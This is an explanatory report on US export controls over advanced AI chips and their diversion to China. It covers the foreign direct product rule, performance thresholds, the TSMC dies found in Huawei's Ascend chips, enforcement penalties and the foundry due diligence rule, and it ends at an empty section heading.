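# US export controls and the diversion of AI chips to China through allied and partner countries

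## How US chip controls reach companies in other countries

The United States requires a license before anyone sends an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chip to China. These controls, which began in October 2022, depend on foreign companies more than most export controls do. American firms design most of the leading AI processors, but factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them, and companies across Asia, Europe and the Americas build them into servers, resell them and run them. A chip can change hands several times outside the US, and each handover may lead to what officials call diversion, in which the chip goes to a user, use or country the US government has not authorized.

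The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the controls. According to BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), advanced chips could help China modernize its military, improve its weapons design and run mass surveillance.

### The path of one processor

The H100, for example, is a processor that Nvidia began selling in 2022 and that AI companies bought in huge numbers to train their models. Nvidia designs it in California with software from two other American companies, Synopsys and Cadence. Nvidia owns no chip factory, so it sends the design to TSMC in Taiwan, a foundry, which is a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. TSMC prints the circuits onto silicon wafers, a stage that US rules call front-end fabrication, and each wafer yields dozens of separate dies.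 The machines on its production lines come from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the US, Tokyo Electron in Japan and ASML in the Netherlands. ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that cutting-edge AI chips need, according to *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS.

The die needs memory that can supply data fast enough. SK Hynix in South Korea makes high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. TSMC mounts the die and the memory stacks on one slice of silicon. Much of the industry leaves assembly, packaging and testing to specialist companies known as OSATs (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test), such as ASE of Taiwan and Amkor, an American company with large plants in South Korea.

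Taiwanese manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, and American ones such as Dell and Supermicro, then build the chips into servers, typically with eight H100s in each. Their plants may be in Taiwan, Mexico, Malaysia or the US. Big cloud companies buy servers directly, while smaller buyers often go through a distributor, perhaps in Singapore. The servers are installed in data centers, whose operators may rent out the computing power to customers in other countries. Those customers have remote access, meaning they use the chips without possessing them.

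Even this is a simplified route. CSIS cites an Accenture estimate that the inputs to a typical chip could cross international borders 70 times or more before the chip reaches the end customer. The last stages of the route have also moved. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), an article by lawyers in the National Law Review, reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to appear regularly among the top ten importers of AI chips as BIS tightened its controls on China, ranking far higher than the size of their economies would suggest.

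### What "subject to the EAR" means

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover exports from the US, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers to a new user or use within a single foreign country. Shipping a server from Taiwan to Malaysia is a re-export, and its later sale by one Malaysian company to another is a transfer.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has authority over any of these movements only if the item is "subject to the EAR". Its *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* lists several ways an item can get that status. All items physically in the US have it, including goods in transit between two other countries, and so do all US-origin items, wherever they are. For example, a chip made in Arizona is still subject to the EAR after five resales in Asia.

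Foreign-made goods are subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) if they contain enough controlled US content. The threshold is usually more than 25 percent of the item's value, or more than 10 percent for shipments to Cuba and countries that the US designates as sponsors of terrorism. For example, a foreign-made machine with 20 percent controlled US content by value would be subject to the EAR if shipped to Iran but not if shipped to Vietnam. For a few kinds of goods, any controlled US content is enough.

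Most everyday goods that are subject to the EAR can go to most countries without a license. Whether a shipment needs one depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what. BIS keeps a control list that assigns a code, the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), to each kind of sensitive item. Advanced AI chips have the code 3A090, and computers that contain them have 4A090.

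### The foreign direct product rule

H100 dies are designed with American software and made in Taiwan on American machines, but they may contain few US components. BIS reaches such chips through the foreign direct product rule, which makes some foreign-made goods subject to the EAR because US technology, software or equipment was used to make them. A "direct product" is the immediate result of using a technology or a piece of software.

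The regulations contain about a dozen versions, and the one for advanced computing has a product test and a destination test. To meet the product test, the item must be an AI chip under 3A090, a computer under 4A090 or one of a few related items, and it must also have one of two links to the US:

- It is the direct product of certain technology or software that is itself subject to the EAR.
- It comes from a plant, or from a "major component" of a plant, that is the direct product of certain US-origin technology or software. A major component is any equipment essential to production, testing machines included, and the equipment may itself come from a foreign factory.

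Nvidia designs the H100 with American software and TSMC makes it on American machines, but either link alone would be enough to make the chip subject to the EAR. If a Chinese company designed an AI chip without any American software and TSMC made it on the same production line, that chip would still be subject to the EAR.

BIS wrote the destination test in October 2022 for goods bound for China, but the test now covers any location in the world, so it excludes almost nothing. It also covers chips that will be built into a server, another computer or other equipment. In November 2026 BIS kept this worldwide reach while removing most of the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's plan for worldwide licensing. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls the decision to keep the worldwide reach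 a major development.

Other versions of the rule depend on the buyer. Exports to foreign companies and bodies on the US Entity List need a license, which is usually refused. If a company's entry on the list carries a certain footnote, the rule covers a much wider range of foreign-made goods bound for it. Versions for chipmaking tools date from December 2024. The legal article *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*, published on Mondaq, concluded that these affect virtually every such tool in the world, because BIS presumes that the tools contain chips of US origin.

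Companies mostly have to determine for themselves whether an item is subject to the EAR. A server maker may ask its supplier to certify that an item would be subject to the EAR, and BIS offers a model certificate, but BIS does not consider the certificate a sufficient check on its own. BIS can also tell a company directly that an item is subject to the EAR and needs a license. It may do so orally, followed by written notice within two working days.

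### What a seller is taken to know

Many of these requirements apply only if the seller has "knowledge" of where an item is going or what will happen to it. The definition, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2004) quoted it, covers positive knowledge and "awareness of a high probability" that a circumstance exists or will occur. BIS may infer that awareness if a person consciously disregarded known facts or willfully avoided learning the facts.

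The standard has been in the EAR since 1996 and matches the one in the US law against bribing foreign officials, according to a post on NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a New York University law blog. The post sums it up as "What did you really think was happening?"

A distributor in Singapore might get an order for 500 AI servers from a company that is three months old, has no data center and wants delivery to a freight forwarder. Even if nobody has told the distributor that the servers will go on to China, an investigator would ask why it believed they would not. BIS publishes lists of such warning signs, called red flags, and expects sellers to resolve them before shipping. A seller may be generally aware that some AI chips end up in China without being aware that a particular shipment probably will, and much of the argument in enforcement cases is about awareness that falls between the two.

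### Which chips count as advanced

The October 2022 rule measured a chip by its computing speed and the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) judged that such chips gave "nearly comparable AI model training capability", as quoted by CSIS. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped link speed and adopted two measures that are harder to design around.

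The main one is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each of these is one multiplication plus one addition, hence the factor of 2. Bit length is the length of the numbers the chip multiplies. If a chip can work at several lengths, the highest result counts. The second measure relates this to size:

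Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimeters

The applicable area is the area of the logic dies that use non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind that advanced factories make. A chip falls under 3A090.a, the top tier, if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92.

The H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 494.7 trillion multiply-accumulates. Its TPP is 2 × 494.7 × 16, or about 15,800. Its die measures 814 square millimeters, so its performance density is about 19.4. Both figures are more than three times their thresholds. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats TechCrunch's estimate that 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100 chips, or 16,000 TPP each, which is close to the TPP calculated here.

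The density test is meant to stop designers from evading the controls by splitting a powerful chip into smaller ones. A designer could divide the H100 into four chips, each with a TPP of just under 4,000, and sell them to be wired back together. Each would fall below the 4,800 TPP threshold, but its density would still be 19.4.

A lower tier, 3A090.b, covers weaker data center chips, and 3A090.c covers HBM. Companies can still design chips that fall just below the thresholds, as Nvidia did with the H20, which it made for the Chinese market. The H20 has a TPP of about 2,370, and one branch of the lower tier starts at 2,400. Its density is about 2.9, and the other branch starts at 3.2. In April 2025, Nvidia disclosed that the government had told it to get a license for the H20 anyway.

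### Where the chip goes, and to whom

BIS sorts countries into groups. Country Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo: China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others. US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, and the chip rules treat Macau like a D:5 country. Group D:1 contains countries that raise national security concerns, and D:4 contains those that raise missile technology concerns. Close partners are in groups such as A:1 and A:5.

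A shipment has to pass each of the separate license tests. Comparing sales of the same chip, the H100, to different buyers shows these tests most clearly.

Selling advanced chips to a buyer in Vietnam requires a license because of the destination. Since 2023, BIS has required one for advanced chips bound for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except those that also belong to certain partner groups. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) counted 43 countries and described the step as a move against transshipment through third countries. A law firm's summary, Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), counts about 40 just before November 2026, when BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and about 45 since.

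An H100 sold to a subsidiary in Germany passes the destination test but still needs a license if the buyer's ultimate parent, the company at the top of its chain of ownership, has its headquarters in Beijing. Without this test, a Chinese company could get around the rules by opening an office in Frankfurt. An end user on the Entity List can also trigger the license requirement, whatever its address, and so can the end use. Foreign-made parts for a supercomputer in China need a license. Since November 2026, advanced chips have also needed one if they are for a data center, in any country, that gives Chinese companies large-scale remote access.

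BIS also restricts what "US persons", which include citizens and companies, may do to support advanced chipmaking in China, even if no item in the transaction is subject to the EAR.

BIS can approve exports that require a license. It judges applications under policies that range from a presumption of denial to a presumption of approval, and these policies have changed with politics, even for China.

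### Why foreign companies comply

CSIS found that no allied country has a real equivalent of the foreign direct product rule. US agents cannot search a factory in Taiwan on their own authority, and TSMC and SK Hynix follow the rule mainly because they depend on the US.

Foreign chipmakers depend first on equipment, because a modern chip plant needs a constant supply of spare parts, software updates and visits from the toolmakers' engineers. BIS can put a foreign company on the Entity List or issue a denial order against it, which forbids others, including foreigners, to deal with it in items subject to the EAR. Either step could slowly stop production at a foundry that runs American tools. Foundries also depend on American design software, because most of their customers use it to design the chips they order. Chipmakers depend on the American market too. North American customers provide most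 of TSMC's revenue, and SK Hynix sells its most profitable memory to Nvidia.

The US also puts pressure on foreign governments. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new license requirements or a move to a less favorable country group.

The US also needs its partners. It has no substitute for ASML's machines, and CSIS quotes a US official who conceded in 2022 that unilateral controls "will lose effectiveness over time" if other countries do not join. China is pressing partners not to join, and its ambassador to the Netherlands said in an interview that closer Dutch alignment with the US would have consequences. US regulations make a concession to partners on one class of lithography equipment. BIS gives up its strictest claim over foreign machines with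 American content if the exporting country has put the equipment on its own control list, as Japan did in July 2023 and the Netherlands in September 2024.

Dependence on US technology gives a foundry or server maker a strong reason not to be caught breaking the rules, but a weaker reason to check carefully who its customers sell to, since those buyers may be several sales away and their orders are profitable.

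### The main rules, October 2022 to November 2026

- October 7, 2022: BIS created 3A090 and 4A090 and extended the foreign direct product rule to advanced chips and supercomputers for China.
- October 17, 2023: BIS adopted performance density, widened licensing to groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and added the ultimate parent test.
- December 2, 2024: BIS put controls on HBM, extended its reach over foreign chipmaking tools and added 140 names to the Entity List.
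- January 15, 2025: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) set up worldwide licensing for AI chips, which BIS never enforced.
- January 16, 2025: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) made foundries and chip packagers presume that certain advanced chips fall under 3A090.a.
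- May 2025: BIS announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule.
- November 2025: the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended, until November 9, 2026 absent an extension, a rule that applied Entity List limits to companies at least half owned by listed ones.
- January 15, 2026: with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the agency began case-by-case review of licenses to sell chips of the class of Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100, to China and Macau.
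- July 2026: BIS gave the United Arab Emirates more favorable treatment in its country groups.
- November 19, 2026: BIS began to control remote access through data centers, added five license countries, tightened the foundry rules and formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule.

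## How dies made by TSMC reached Huawei

The United States added Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company that also designs China's leading AI chips, to its Entity List in 2019. In 2020 the Commerce Department extended the foreign direct product rule to stop foreign factories from making chips for Huawei. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, Huawei had planned for TSMC to make a 7-nanometer (nm) AI processor that year, and the change cut off its supply. Nanometer figures are names for manufacturing generations, and smaller numbers mean more advanced ones. TSMC says it has supplied nothing to Huawei since mid-September 2020. In 2024, a TSMC die was found in Huawei's best AI chip.

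### The discovery

The chip was the Ascend 910B, which Chinese companies buy as an alternative to Nvidia's processors. TechInsights, a Canadian research firm, took one apart in 2024 and found the TSMC die. According to unnamed sources in a Reuters report carried by The Japan Times (2024), TechInsights warned TSMC before publishing, and TSMC then notified the US Commerce Department in early October. According to Taipei Times (2025), TSMC later confirmed the notice in its annual report, writing that in October 2024 it told the US and Taiwanese governments that a chip it made for a customer might have gone to a restricted company.

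Li's *TSMC flags potential Huawei chip violation to US, raising export control concerns* describes TSMC as more active. Citing Reuters and Bloomberg, Li reported that TSMC alerted US authorities after it received a suspicious order for a chip resembling Huawei's Ascend processor. Both accounts could be true, since a warning from TechInsights would have given TSMC a reason to check its orders.

Fortune's *TSMC cuts off a customer that was secretly funneling chips to Huawei* (2024) reported that a Taipei official had confirmed TSMC stopped shipments to one customer that month. Two people told Reuters that the customer was Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and that the chips it had ordered matched the die in the 910B, according to The Jakarta Post's *TSMC suspended shipments to China firm after chip found on Huawei processor* (2024). Micree Zhan founded Sophgo in 2019, as Asia Times noted. Zhan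 had earlier co-founded Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency mining equipment.

Sophgo said it had "never engaged in any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei" and had followed US export law. It said it had sent TSMC a detailed investigation report to prove this. Huawei said it had produced no chips through TSMC since the 2020 rule took effect, according to The Korea Times (2024). Reuters could not determine how the die got into Huawei's product.

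### Washington's response

In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending Chinese customers chips of 7 nm or below that were suitable for AI. TSMC told Alibaba, Baidu and others that it would halt production of their most advanced chips from November 13, according to *Further Chip Restrictions on China*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Each customer would then need explicit US permission for these chips. The order therefore affected large Chinese companies that nobody had connected to the Huawei die.

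Two months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) named 16 companies, 14 in China and two in Singapore, most of them Sophgo units. BIS gave three grounds: the companies helped develop advanced chips that further China's weapons and surveillance programs, they supplied Chinese public security bodies, and they "pose a risk of diversion to Huawei". BIS did not say that Sophgo had passed chips to Huawei. A committee of several US departments decides on listings by majority vote, and it needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that a company has acted against US interests or poses a significant risk of doing so.

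The practical effect is still severe. BIS presumes that it will deny any license to sell the 16 companies items subject to the EAR. Their entries also carry footnote 4, which widens the foreign direct product rule, so a foundry in Taiwan or South Korea cannot easily take over from TSMC. On the same day, BIS announced new due diligence duties for all foundries and chip packagers.

### How many dies Huawei obtained

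Published estimates of how many dies Huawei obtained range from more than 2 million to almost 3 million. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend 910B dies and that Huawei had all of them. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the think tank RAND, estimated that TSMC had made nearly 3 million chips matching Sophgo's design and that they had probably ended up with Huawei, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal (2025). Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), writing for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, put the figure at 2.9 million in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* and estimate that Huawei bought about $500 million of 7 nm wafers through Sophgo.

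All of these figures come from unnamed officials or outside analysts. The physical evidence is better on where the dies were made than on how many there were. Patel and colleagues wrote that the US government, TechInsights and others had obtained samples of the 910B and its successor, the 910C, and that every sample contained TSMC dies.

To finish an Ascend chip, a packager has to mount its die or dies beside stacks of HBM, and some chips fail at this step. The 910B uses one die and the 910C uses two, so 2.9 million dies would be enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. CSIS's lower die count would be enough for 1 million 910Cs if Huawei used every die for them. Industry sources told CSIS that only about 75 percent of 910Cs survived packaging, which would leave about 750,000.

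### What the dies did for Huawei's output

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues estimated in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025) that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 would be 910Cs. Those shipments would take about 2 million dies, or about 2.4 million if a quarter of the 910Cs failed in packaging. The TSMC dies alone could therefore have supplied every Ascend chip of those two years, though some dies came from Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest foundry. CSIS reported in March 2025 that only about 20 percent of SMIC's advanced dies worked, and that SMIC was processing about 20,000 7 nm wafers a month.

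The stockpile let Huawei sell AI chips for about two years while SMIC improved. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the stockpile to run out within nine months. They expected SMIC to have enough capacity by then, with HBM replacing dies as the main limit on production. By their count, China had obtained 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, mostly from Samsung before the US controls on HBM took effect.

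The chips are useful but well behind Nvidia's. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reportedly found that a 910C delivers about 60 percent of an H100's performance when running finished models and is unattractive for training them. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and it also names HBM as the main bottleneck.

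Patel and colleagues also believe that Huawei kept using shell companies to order from TSMC after Sophgo lost access, both for network switch chips and for a data center processor made on the more advanced 5 nm process. This is their own assessment, and it conflicts with TSMC's statement that it has not supplied Huawei since 2020. If they are right, checks limited to AI chips would miss other chips that data centers need.

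### The investigation and the penalty formula

In April 2025 Reuters reported that the Commerce Department was investigating TSMC's work for Sophgo and that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. Two unnamed people gave it that figure, and said it came from the formula in US export control law. Under that formula, the maximum civil penalty is

maximum per violation = the greater of $364,992 or 2 × the value of the transaction

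The fixed amount given is for 2024 and rises each year with inflation. Large wafer orders are worth far more than that, so TSMC's maximum penalty would be twice the value of the orders. If Sophgo's orders came to $500 million, the maximum would be $1 billion.

The maximum also depends on the number of dies. At $500 million for 2.9 million dies, each cost about $170. Two million dies at that price would be worth about $345 million, and the maximum would fall to about $690 million. The reported figure of $1 billion or more therefore fits the higher estimates of the number of dies better.

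BIS often settles for much less than the maximum. In 2023 the American hard drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million over shipments to Huawei worth more than $1.1 billion, or about 27 percent of their value. The same rate on $500 million of wafers would give a fine of about $136 million. BIS can also impose the maximum, as it did in February 2026 when it fined the toolmaker Applied Materials $252.5 million over goods worth about $126 million, according to Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update*. It can also deny a company export privileges, which would threaten a foundry that uses American tools more than a fine would.

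Politics could make a settlement harsher or more lenient. Jeffrey Kessler, who now heads BIS, called the reports of TSMC chips reaching Huawei "a huge concern" at a Senate hearing in February 2025. A few days later, TSMC announced at the White House that it would invest another $100 billion in the US.

### The GlobalFoundries penalty

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already penalized one foundry, GlobalFoundries, over a Chinese customer. GlobalFoundries is an American company with plants in the US, Germany and Singapore. In its *Proposed Charging Letter* (2024), BIS accused the company of making 74 unlicensed shipments, worth $17.1 million in total, between February 2021 and October 2022 to SJ Semiconductor, a Chinese chip packager with ties to SMIC.

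In early 2020, a Chinese chip designer that was a GlobalFoundries customer chose SJ Semiconductor to package its wafers. SJ Semiconductor was on no US list until BIS added it to the Entity List that December. GlobalFoundries' software screened the "ship to" party in every order, but somebody had entered the designer's name in that field and SJ Semiconductor's in the address field, so the software did not block the shipments. For another customer that used SJ Semiconductor, staff filled in the form correctly, and the software blocked the shipments until BIS granted a license.

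The maximum penalty for each shipment was the greater of $364,992 and twice the shipment's value. BIS's schedule gives the value of every shipment, and for 23 of the 74, twice the value was the greater amount. The maximum for all 74 was therefore about $48.5 million. GlobalFoundries paid $500,000, about 1 percent of that. BIS explained in *BIS Imposes $500,000 Mitigated Penalty Against GlobalFoundries For 74 Shipments* (2024) that the company had disclosed the shipments itself, cooperated and fixed the problem.

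The GlobalFoundries case is a mixed precedent for TSMC. BIS was lenient because GlobalFoundries disclosed its violation, and TSMC also went to the government, although apparently only after TechInsights had contacted it. But BIS still brought charges, even though the violation came from a data entry error and BIS did not accuse GlobalFoundries of intending to evade the rules. GlobalFoundries' wafers were also of a kind that needs no license for most buyers in China, whereas TSMC's dies became the core of the Ascend, the country's leading AI chip.

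### What a foundry can know from a design file

In its defense, TSMC wrote in its annual report that its place in the supply chain "inherently limits its visibility" into who uses the finished products, according to Bloomberg Law's *TSMC Warns of Limits of Ability to Keep Its AI Chips* (2025). The company also says it is committed to complying with the law and is cooperating with the Commerce Department.

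A customer sends a foundry a layout file, which records the shapes to print on each layer of the chip. The foundry can use this file to calculate the exact area of the die and estimate the number of transistors. Its engineers can often recognize large repeated blocks, such as the multiplier arrays that do most of an AI chip's computation, and the wide connections that HBM needs. They cannot tell from the file who will buy the finished product, or the chip's exact TPP, which depends partly on the clock speed the designer chooses.

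This makes the defense strongest against a charge that TSMC knowingly supplied Huawei, which would require evidence that TSMC was aware of a high probability that Sophgo's dies were going there. The layout file alone would hardly show that, and Sophgo says its dies were not going to Huawei. As an affiliate of a company that sells mining machines, Sophgo might also have had ordinary reasons to order chips in large numbers.

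But US rules also require a license to make advanced AI chips for any company headquartered in China, and TSMC knew that Sophgo was based there. On this basis, Heim argued that TSMC should not have made the chip for a Chinese company at all, because it was designed for AI, and that the risk of diversion to Huawei made the decision worse. His argument depends on whether the die exceeded the performance thresholds in force when TSMC made it, and the government has not published its analysis of the design.

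TSMC may also have been able to compare the order with earlier Ascend chips, since it made them for Huawei until 2020. If Li's account is right, TSMC did recognize the resemblance in at least one order. It would then be harder to argue that a foundry cannot recognize such a resemblance, and the dispute would be about when TSMC checked for it.

### Where the case stands

By early December 2026, 26 months after TSMC notified Washington, no charge, settlement or fine against the company had become public. GlobalFoundries, by comparison, settled about 19 months after its first disclosure. Patel and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that TSMC "is being fined", but Reuters had reported only a possible penalty.

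Pressure on foundries has continued through new rules. In June 2026, two US senators, one from each party, urged the administration to stop companies such as TSMC from making advanced AI chips for the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026). After BIS tightened its foundry rules in November, TSMC told affected Chinese customers to pause orders at 16 nm and below unless they had a US license, according to unnamed people quoted by Reuters and cited in *美國核准AI晶片銷陸引爆國會調查* on the Taiwanese news site UDN. TSMC declined to comment on market rumors and said it would follow the new rules.

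## What foundries and chip packagers must check before they ship

Before 2025, foundries judged each order mainly by the customer's description and a list of warning signs, because a layout file does not show who will use the finished chip. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued what lawyers call the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. Foundries and chip packagers must now presume that almost any advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip, unless BIS trusts the designer or a trusted company has estimated the number of transistors. BIS narrowed these exceptions on November 19, 2026, and within days newspapers reported that TSMC and Samsung were holding back shipments.

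### Why BIS stopped relying on the designer's word

In October 2023, BIS told foundries to treat any chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as a red flag, whatever the customer said about its performance. BIS later concluded that a chip with fewer than 50 billion transistors could also exceed the 3A090 limits. A customer could order a die with just under 50 billion transistors, then hire a separate packager to build it into a controlled product that the foundry would never see.

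Packaging chips in-house did not fully solve the problem. Some contracts bar a foundry from analyzing a customer's design file, and BIS acknowledged that performance is hard to judge from the file.

BIS therefore based the new rule on facts that a customer cannot easily misstate. A foundry knows which manufacturing process it used, and it can work out the transistor count with the packager. Neither fact measures computing power, so the rule initially covers many chips that have nothing to do with AI and relies on exemptions to release them.

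### The presumption

The rule covers logic chips, which process data rather than store it, if a foundry makes them at the 16/14 nanometer (nm) node or below, or with non-planar transistors at any node. Phones, laptops, cars and network equipment use such chips.

A foundry or packager that wants to export, re-export or transfer an advanced logic chip must presume that the chip falls under 3A090.a, the top tier of AI chips, and that its designer made or marketed it for data centers. The second presumption matters because 3A090 otherwise exempts chips for other uses if their total processing performance (TPP) is below 4,800. For example, a driver-assistance processor with a TPP of 2,000 and a performance density of 6.7 exceeds the lower pair of thresholds for 3A090.a. It stays out of that tier only because of the exemption, which it loses if the presumption stands.

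The presumption obliges the foundry to follow every requirement for 3A090.a, including a license wherever the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) require one, but does not itself ban the shipment. Finished AI servers have their own control list codes and fall outside the presumption, so this duty applies mostly when a foundry sends chips to a designer or a packager.

Companies had until January 31, 2025 to comply. They can overcome the presumption based on the designer's status or, for some designers, the transistor count.

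### Approved and authorized designers

An approved designer is a company on a list that BIS publishes. The first list had 33 names, including Nvidia, AMD and Apple, as well as Boeing, Tesla and the payments company Block. Most are American. The others include Infineon of Germany, NXP of the Netherlands, Sony of Japan, and MediaTek and Realtek of Taiwan.

The interagency committee that decides who goes on the Entity List also decides which companies are approved. It considers a company's export control record, its ownership and its ability to prevent diversion. An applicant must list the advanced chips it expects to design, describe its dealings with governments and militaries, and agree to on-site reviews by US officials. BIS will not consider companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country such as China. It reasoned that such companies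 could be heavily pressured to give foundries false information.

BIS meant authorized status for designers it had not yet vetted but whose home countries it considered low risk. The designer must be headquartered in Taiwan or a partner country in group A:1 or A:5, have no location or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, and give the foundry information to pass on to BIS.

Until April 13, 2026, any designer that met these conditions was authorized. Since then a designer must also have applied for approved status, and its authorization expires 180 days after the application unless BIS has approved it by then. A company that applied on April 13 and was not approved in time would have lost its authorization on October 10, 2026. The time limit gives designers a reason to apply, but a legitimate company can lose its authorization if BIS is slow to decide.

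A chip designer's approved or authorized status also makes it easier to ship its chips between factories. The Advanced Compute Manufacturing license exception lets companies send AI chips to private firms for development, production or storage, if neither the firms nor their parent companies are in Macau or a D:5 country. The January 2025 rule limited the exception to 3A090.a chips from approved or authorized designers. A foundry in Taiwan could use it to send Nvidia's dies to a packaging plant in Malaysia, but not the dies of an unvetted start-up.

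### Counting transistors

If the designer is neither approved nor authorized, the chip itself may overcome the presumption. The foundry can package the chip in its own plant outside Macau and the D:5 countries, or one of 24 approved packagers can do so. The company that does the packaging must then attest to the finished chip's transistor count:

- below 30 billion, with or without HBM
- below 35 billion without HBM, for shipments completed in 2027
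- below 40 billion without HBM, for shipments completed in 2029 or later

The limit was 30 billion transistors for every chip in 2025 and 2026, so leaving out HBM helps a designer only from 2027. BIS gave no figure for 2028 when it explained the rule.

The count is an estimate with a fixed method:

Approximated transistor count = transistor density of the process × die area

Transistor density here means the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimeter, not the number the designer used. A foundry can therefore calculate the transistor count without examining the design, and a customer cannot lower the count by arguing that its layout is sparse. If a package contains several advanced logic dies, their counts are added together.

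Suppose a 7 nm process fits 90 million transistors into a square millimeter. A 100-square-millimeter phone processor then counts as 9 billion transistors, and a die as large as the H100's, at 814 square millimeters, counts as 73 billion. A die reaches the 30 billion limit at about 333 square millimeters. At 16 nm, with roughly 29 million transistors per square millimeter, a die would have to exceed 1,000 square millimeters to reach the limit. A standard lithography machine cannot print one that large in a single exposure, so practically any single-die chip at 16 nm would pass if a qualifying company packaged it.

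The approved packagers include ASE, Amkor, Samsung, Intel, TSMC and GlobalFoundries, which BIS penalized in 2024 for shipping wafers to a Chinese packager on the Entity List. If a foundry sends bare dies to a packager that is not on the list, nobody can make the attestation and the presumption still applies. This is meant to prevent customers from ordering modest dies and having an obscure company join several of them in one package.

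### Reports and the vetting form

The rule also requires foundries to report to BIS every quarter on the 3A090.a chips they make for authorized designers. The report gives each designer's name and a contact, the products and model numbers, and the quantity sold. The first report was due on May 31, 2025. Foundries do not have to report on approved designers, because BIS has already vetted them.

The report must be accompanied by a form with 21 yes-or-no questions about the designer. Some are questions any careful seller would ask, such as whether the company lacks a website or has listed a freight forwarder as the final destination. Others require research, such as whether the designer's senior managers or lead engineers overlap with those of a company on US screening lists, and whether any entity in its corporate hierarchy is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. The foundry must also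 ask whether the customer is paying more than the market price. Any "yes" that the foundry cannot explain counts as a red flag.

The form would catch a careless shell company more easily than a careful one, which can set up a website, use a company email address and hire engineers with no link to a listed firm. But the quarterly reports let BIS compare customers across foundries, which no foundry can do for itself.

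### The gap that opened in May 2025

The January 2025 rule established how a foundry must classify a chip, but other provisions determine whether a chip in that class needs a license. When BIS wrote the rule, its AI Diffusion Rule was about to require a license for 3A090.a chips in every country, so an unvetted designer anywhere would have needed a license to receive its dies.

In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which included the worldwide license requirement. In the summer of 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, warned the head of BIS in a letter that, as a result, it was no longer clear whether a foundry could send unpackaged advanced dies to unapproved designers outside China without the checks in the 2025 rule, according to extracts published by the committee (*Moolenaar*, 2026).

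For example, a start-up in Malaysia with no visible Chinese owner might have ordered unpackaged 7 nm dies of 600 square millimeters. Each die would have counted as having 54 billion transistors, and the foundry would have had to presume that it was an AI chip. But AI chips did not need a license for Malaysia at that time, so the foundry could have argued that the presumption made no practical difference unless it knew of a Chinese parent or a planned diversion.

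Moolenaar noted that many companies already read the worldwide requirement as still applying to foundries, so companies may have rarely, if ever, used the gap. He worried that the rest of the industry could adopt the looser reading or cite it as a defense in a future enforcement case.

The letter's main example is weaker than its legal argument. Moolenaar wrote that exports of this kind had let Huawei obtain millions of dies from TSMC through Sophgo, which he called a front company for Huawei. Sophgo denies any business relationship with Huawei. TSMC made those dies before the January 2025 rule existed. Sophgo was also openly based in China, and exporting AI chips there already required a license. The gap concerned designers outside China whose ties to China the foundry did not know about.

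In a letter, Moolenaar proposed that BIS either issue guidance confirming that foundries still needed licenses worldwide, or formally repeal the AI Diffusion Rule and write a separate worldwide requirement for foundries and packagers. In November BIS took the second option and went further than he had asked.

### What changed on November 19, 2026

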